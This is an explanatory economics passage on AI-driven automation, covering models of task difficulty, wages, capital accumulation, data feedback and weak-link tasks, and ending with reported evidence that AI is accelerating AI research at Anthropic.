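Korinek and Suh measure a task's difficulty by the computation a machine needs to do it. The hardest task machines can do at a given date sets the frontier of automation, which advances exponentially. If difficulty has an upper bound, machines can do every task by a definite date. For example, if the hardest task needs a million times as much computation as machines can now apply, the frontier must double 20 times. This takes 40 years if it doubles every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, and 10 years if it doubles every six months, as the computation used in leading AI systems had been doing.

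If task difficulty has no upper bound and follows a power law, each doubling of the frontier brings the same fraction of the remaining tasks within reach. This produces Aghion and colleagues' steady path, on which automation never finishes. Suppose firms automate 1 per cent of the remaining tasks a year when the frontier doubles every two years. If it doubled every six months instead, they would automate 4 per cent a year. Growth in the example economy would rise from 2 to 8 per cent but would not explode.

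Wages can fall long before the last task is automated. The table uses the earlier economy, with 100 workers, 400 units of capital and an elasticity between tasks of 0.5, and holds capital fixed as automation advances.

| Automated share | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 154 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 320 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 471 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 500 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 500 | 1.0 |

At first, automation raises wages because it relieves the shortage of labour and makes the economy more productive. Later, wages fall because too many workers crowd into too few tasks. Once the automated share passes K/(K + L), here 80 per cent, some people have to compete with machines at automated tasks, and a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital.

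Saving can reverse the fall in wages. If capital grows to 900 units while machines do 80 per cent of the tasks, the wage recovers from 1 to 3.2. Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Capital keeps up and wages rise for ever if the distribution of task difficulty has a thick enough tail. If the tail is too thin, wages eventually collapse even though some tasks always remain unautomated.

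In the business-as-usual simulation, output and wages grow forever at about the pace of the past century. In two others, all tasks are automated, within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Growth is up to ten times faster in these two, and wages collapse before automation is complete. In a fourth, AI quickly automates a large block of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse there too, but recover once enough capital has accumulated. A sharp fall in wages would therefore not prove that full automation was near.

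Nobody has measured the tail, which is the weakness of this approach. The 20-year and five-year timelines come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. The model's forecasts of growth and wages depend on a belief about the hardest tasks, and the model provides no evidence for that belief.

### Machines that learn from the work itself

Farboodi and colleagues explain what might expand the frontier of automation. Doing a task produces data that can be used to train a machine, so people who do the remaining tasks train their own replacements. If D is the stock of data on a task, a unit of capital can do D^μ units of that task, where μ is between zero and one. With μ at 0.2, doubling the data makes machines only 15 per cent more productive.

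If the capital stock is fixed and tasks are complements, machines still eventually take over nearly all tasks, but very slowly. The share of tasks left to people is proportional to t^(−μ/(1−μ)). With μ at 0.2, halving that share takes 15 times as long as the process has already lasted.

Capital accumulation changes the result completely. In the version that Farboodi and colleagues use to prove this, all tasks are alike, and with a worker's productivity set to 1, output is

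Y = D^μ K + L.

Production adds to data, so dD/dt = Y, and saving adds to capital, so dK/dt = sY − δK. Human work alone keeps D growing, and eventually machines are productive enough for saving to outweigh depreciation easily. From then on, data and capital both accumulate out of the same output, so K is roughly s times D, and

dD/dt ≈ sD^(1+μ).

Apart from a constant, this is the simple equation for explosive ideas with φ equal to μ. Any positive μ leads to a singularity, and the share of tasks left to people, L/Y, reaches zero on the same date. If μ is 0.2 and output is already growing by 20 per cent a year, the singularity is about 30 years away. With the preferences used earlier for the Euler equation (η = 2), households keep saving, and their saving rate settles at 42 per cent of output.

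The model assumes that tasks are identical and that machines have some ability at every task, which makes machines and people perfect substitutes in the output equation from the first day. Farboodi and colleagues call the assumption of identical tasks largely cosmetic. They are right about the singularity, provided that data improves machines at least a little in every task, since even the task machines do worst then gains data whenever anybody does it. But skeptics of full automation doubt that data meets this condition. If data never improved machines at one essential task, that task would be a weak link and the singularity would not occur.

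Two other assumptions affect the kind of growth that follows. If machine productivity had a ceiling, the economy would become an AK economy with constant growth. If data went out of date, growth would explode only after the economy had built up enough data. Farboodi and colleagues argue that data lasts because a machine that has learned a task can always do it. The argument is more convincing for surgery than for fashion or law.

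### Work that might stay with people

People may want some services because a person provides them. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek, who suggests childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI as examples. They add that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, even though cars and motorboats have replaced them in most uses. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and show that enough of it would let wages keep growing even when machines could do everything.

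Restrepo doubts that people would insist on human workers even for tasks like therapy if a machine matched the best therapist in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. He may underrate how much some people value the relationship itself, but his main argument does not depend on that preference disappearing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand or become infinitely valuable for output to grow without limit, from supplementary work, which need not do either. If only people did some bottleneck work, its price would rise until it was worth automating, however much computing power that took. On this argument, only supplementary work can be left to people, and leaving it to them does not slow growth.

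So growth can take off before automation reaches every task, as long as it reaches the weak links. Restrepo's own model has no singularity, even when machines do science, because he takes the growth of computing power as given. If people could buy more computing power with the extra output, that computing power would raise output further, as capital does in an AK economy.

Human services could also keep a growth explosion from showing up in the statistics. Statisticians weight the growth of each product by its share of spending. If 90 per cent of spending went to human services whose quantity never changed, and output of everything else grew by 50 per cent a year, measured growth would be only 5 per cent a year.

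Governments could reserve some work for people by law. Korinek and Suh mention judges and lawmakers, and find that slowing automation can raise wages a great deal but sacrifices a growing fraction of output. In the example economy, reserving the last task in a hundred would make output two-thirds lower immediately and more than 90 per cent lower within ten years than it would otherwise be. Pressure to repeal such a law would therefore grow if it protected a weak link. Ceremonial work could be protected with little loss of output, but this would hardly affect growth.

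Physical work may also take longer to automate, because robotics has progressed more slowly than software. Open-ended work may remain unautomated because success is hard to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A proof checker can mark a million attempts overnight, but it may take years to learn whether a business strategy worked.

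Even in programming, automatic checks miss many problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Notes* that project maintainers in a March 2026 study would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed automatic tests.

Both arguments suggest a delay more than a permanent limit. People do physical and open-ended work with finite bodies and brains, and they learn it from scarce, late feedback on whether they succeeded. In Farboodi and colleagues' terms, data on such tasks is slow to gather but still useful.

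### How much work must remain to prevent an explosion

If tasks are complements, any fixed remainder of essential human work, however small, prevents an explosion. But if the remainder is small, output can rise a very long way first. In the example economy, this could happen if machines suddenly went from doing 90 per cent of the tasks to doing all but a few, even if neither technology nor the workforce changed again.

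| Tasks left to people | Long-run output, as a multiple of the starting level | Years to reach half of that |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | under 1 |
| 1% | 105 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 10,400 | 55 |

If 1 per cent of tasks remain unautomated, output rises about 50-fold in 26 years, an average of more than 15 per cent a year. Growth then dies away, and workers end up with three-quarters of income. So few unautomated tasks are enough to rule out a singularity, but not to preserve anything like the steady growth and stable factor shares of the Kaldor facts.

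In the Cobb-Douglas case, people must keep a much larger share of the work to prevent a singularity. If they do a share x of the work in both production and research, the loop between ideas and capital has a strength of (λ/β)(1−x)/x, and growth explodes if this is above one. The minimum share is therefore 25 per cent when λ/β is one-third, and 37.5 per cent when it is three-fifths.

Most estimates of σ favour the first case, but they cover the kinds of work that firms have automated so far. The outcome depends on how easily the economy could substitute other tasks for the ones that remain at the end. That elasticity could be well above one for restaurant service and close to zero for repairing the power grid.

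### Evidence from AI research

Automation is now advancing fastest in AI research itself. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of it.

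On these figures, AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In the task model with σ at 0.5, machines would need to take over only about a quarter of the research tasks that people had still been doing if λ is 1, or about two-fifths if λ is 0.5. The acceleration is therefore evidence of feedback from AI to AI research, but it is compatible with machines never mastering a few research tasks.

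METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, less than a year away. He notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the finding about bottlenecks, which is the one that matters most for weak links.

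Programming at Anthropic gives a partial check on whether work that isn't automated limits output. The company reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, infers that coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers achieve, though some of his colleagues disagree. If people had spent half their time on other work, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. An eightfold rise means either that the other work is not a strict bottleneck or that much of the extra code is worth little. One commenter on Kwa's post describes the second case, in which a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

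All this evidence comes from a sector where much of the work is digital and quick to check. The effect of faster AI research on the rest of the economy depends on the tail of hard tasks, which METR did not study. Suppose the frontier of automation began to advance twice as fast everywhere. If the tail follows a power law with no upper limit, firms in the example economy would automate 2 per cent of the remaining tasks a year instead of 1, and growth would rise from 2 to 4 per cent. If there is a hardest task, the remaining time until every task is automated would halve.
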